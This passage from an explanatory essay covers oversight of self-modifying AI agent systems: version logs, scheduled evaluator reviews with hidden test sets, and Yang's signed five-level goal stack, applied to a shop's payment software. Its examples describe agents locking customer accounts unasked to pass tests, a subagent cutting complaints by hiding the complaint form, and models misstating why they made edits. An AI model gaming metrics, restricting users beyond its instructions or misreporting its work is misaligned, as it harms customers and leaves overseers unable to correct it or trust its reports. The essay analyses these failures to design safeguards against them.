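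### Records and a date for reviewing the tests

The fourth choice is what to log. For each version, the developer needs a record of the version it came from, the exact text each agent received, the scores, any failure that prompted the change, and who approved it. This record helps her answer for the system. When the customer asks about his account, she can find the round in which the lock appeared and the test it helped the system pass. She may still not learn why the model wrote it, since a model's stated reason for an edit can be incomplete or wrong.

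Logs fail if agents can edit them, if nobody reads them until a customer complains, or if they are deleted too soon. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But a workflow may contain a much older instruction, copied from version to version, so the developer should keep a workflow's history for as long as any version derived from it is in use.

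Finally, she has to decide when to review the evaluator. A fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, helps because people have little reason to check the evaluator when the score is rising. She should also review it when the shop's policies change or a customer reports a problem that the tests missed. Yang recommends four sets of tests: a public one for development, a private one for deciding which versions to keep, a hidden one for the final check, and a rotating one made from real failures, which would include the case of the man with the lamps.

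Reviews keep the score close to what the shop wants, but they can fail in ordinary ways. A review that only adds past complaints will miss problems that have not happened yet. Each time the developer changes the system because of a result on the hidden set, that set becomes a weaker test of how the system handles unseen cases, and she eventually needs a new one. Correcting the tests may achieve little if she forgets to rescore the archive.

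### A signed stack of goals

These choices leave open how the system should treat goals that it works out for itself. Yang's proposal, dated July 2026, arranges an agent's goals in five levels. The owner or an outside authority signs them digitally, so that a program can detect an unauthorised change. In the shop, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Yang's description | An example from the shop |
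|---|---|---|
| *G*₀ | Safety constitution, which can't be changed | Never take money without the customer's consent |
| *G*₁ | Founding mission | Keep the payment software working |
| *G*₂ | Owner's goal | Each customer pays once per order |
| *G*₃ | Improvement objective drawn from experience | Get better at finding duplicate requests from slow connections |
| *G*₄ | Current task | Repair the bug reported this morning |

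A lower level may narrow a higher one but not override it. If the owner hasn't set a new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal on its own, provided the subgoal stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable standard of success, has a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the limit on autonomy or the system's effect on the outside world. When the agent has nothing else to do, it may, for example, replay failed tasks or test itself, but it may not expand its mission.

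An agent that spent a night practising on duplicate requests from slow connections would easily meet these conditions. It is less clear whether the account lock does. The lock serves the owner's goal, has a measurable result and could come with a time limit. It needs no new permission if the coder can already edit accounts. The shop can reverse it by unlocking the accounts, though the customer may have gone elsewhere by then. The lock needs the owner's approval only if something in the system identifies it as a change in the shop's effect on the outside world. The agent proposing the rule should not decide whether it is such a change.

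The word "narrow" also needs a definition. One natural reading is that goal *h* narrows goal *g* if every outcome that satisfies *h* also satisfies *g*:

*S*(*h*) ⊆ *S*(*g*)

Here *S* is the set of outcomes that satisfy a goal. The help-page subagent's goal of fewer complaints filed sounds narrower than the shop owner's goal, but it doesn't meet this definition, because hiding the form would reduce the complaints filed without giving any customer less reason to complain. A digital signature shows only who approved the words and whether anyone has altered them since, so a person or a model has to compare the meanings of the two goals to detect the failure.

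Even a perfect comparison would let some bad subgoals through. "Prevent double charges by locking accounts" narrows "prevent double charges", since every outcome that satisfies the first satisfies the second. Only another statement higher in the stack, such as the developer's instruction not to restrict accounts, would rule it out. Although the stack can keep a subgoal from replacing her goal, it can't supply limits she forgot to write.

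The order of the levels is also questionable. Yang places the improvement objective, which the agent may have derived itself, above the current task, so on a literal reading this morning's bug report can narrow the agent's own objective but not override it. If the agent is trying to become faster and the developer asks for a slow, careful repair, speed seems to take priority. She could avoid this by putting her request at the owner's level, but it would be simpler to rank every objective the agent derives below every instruction a person gives.

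Nobody has yet shown that the design works. Yang presents it as a systems proposal and reports neither an implementation nor a controlled study with people. In one trial, researchers could replace the owner's goal and check whether the agent drops the improvement objectives it derived from the old one. In another, they could offer the agent subgoals that sound narrower but aren't, such as the one about the help page, and count how many it adopts.
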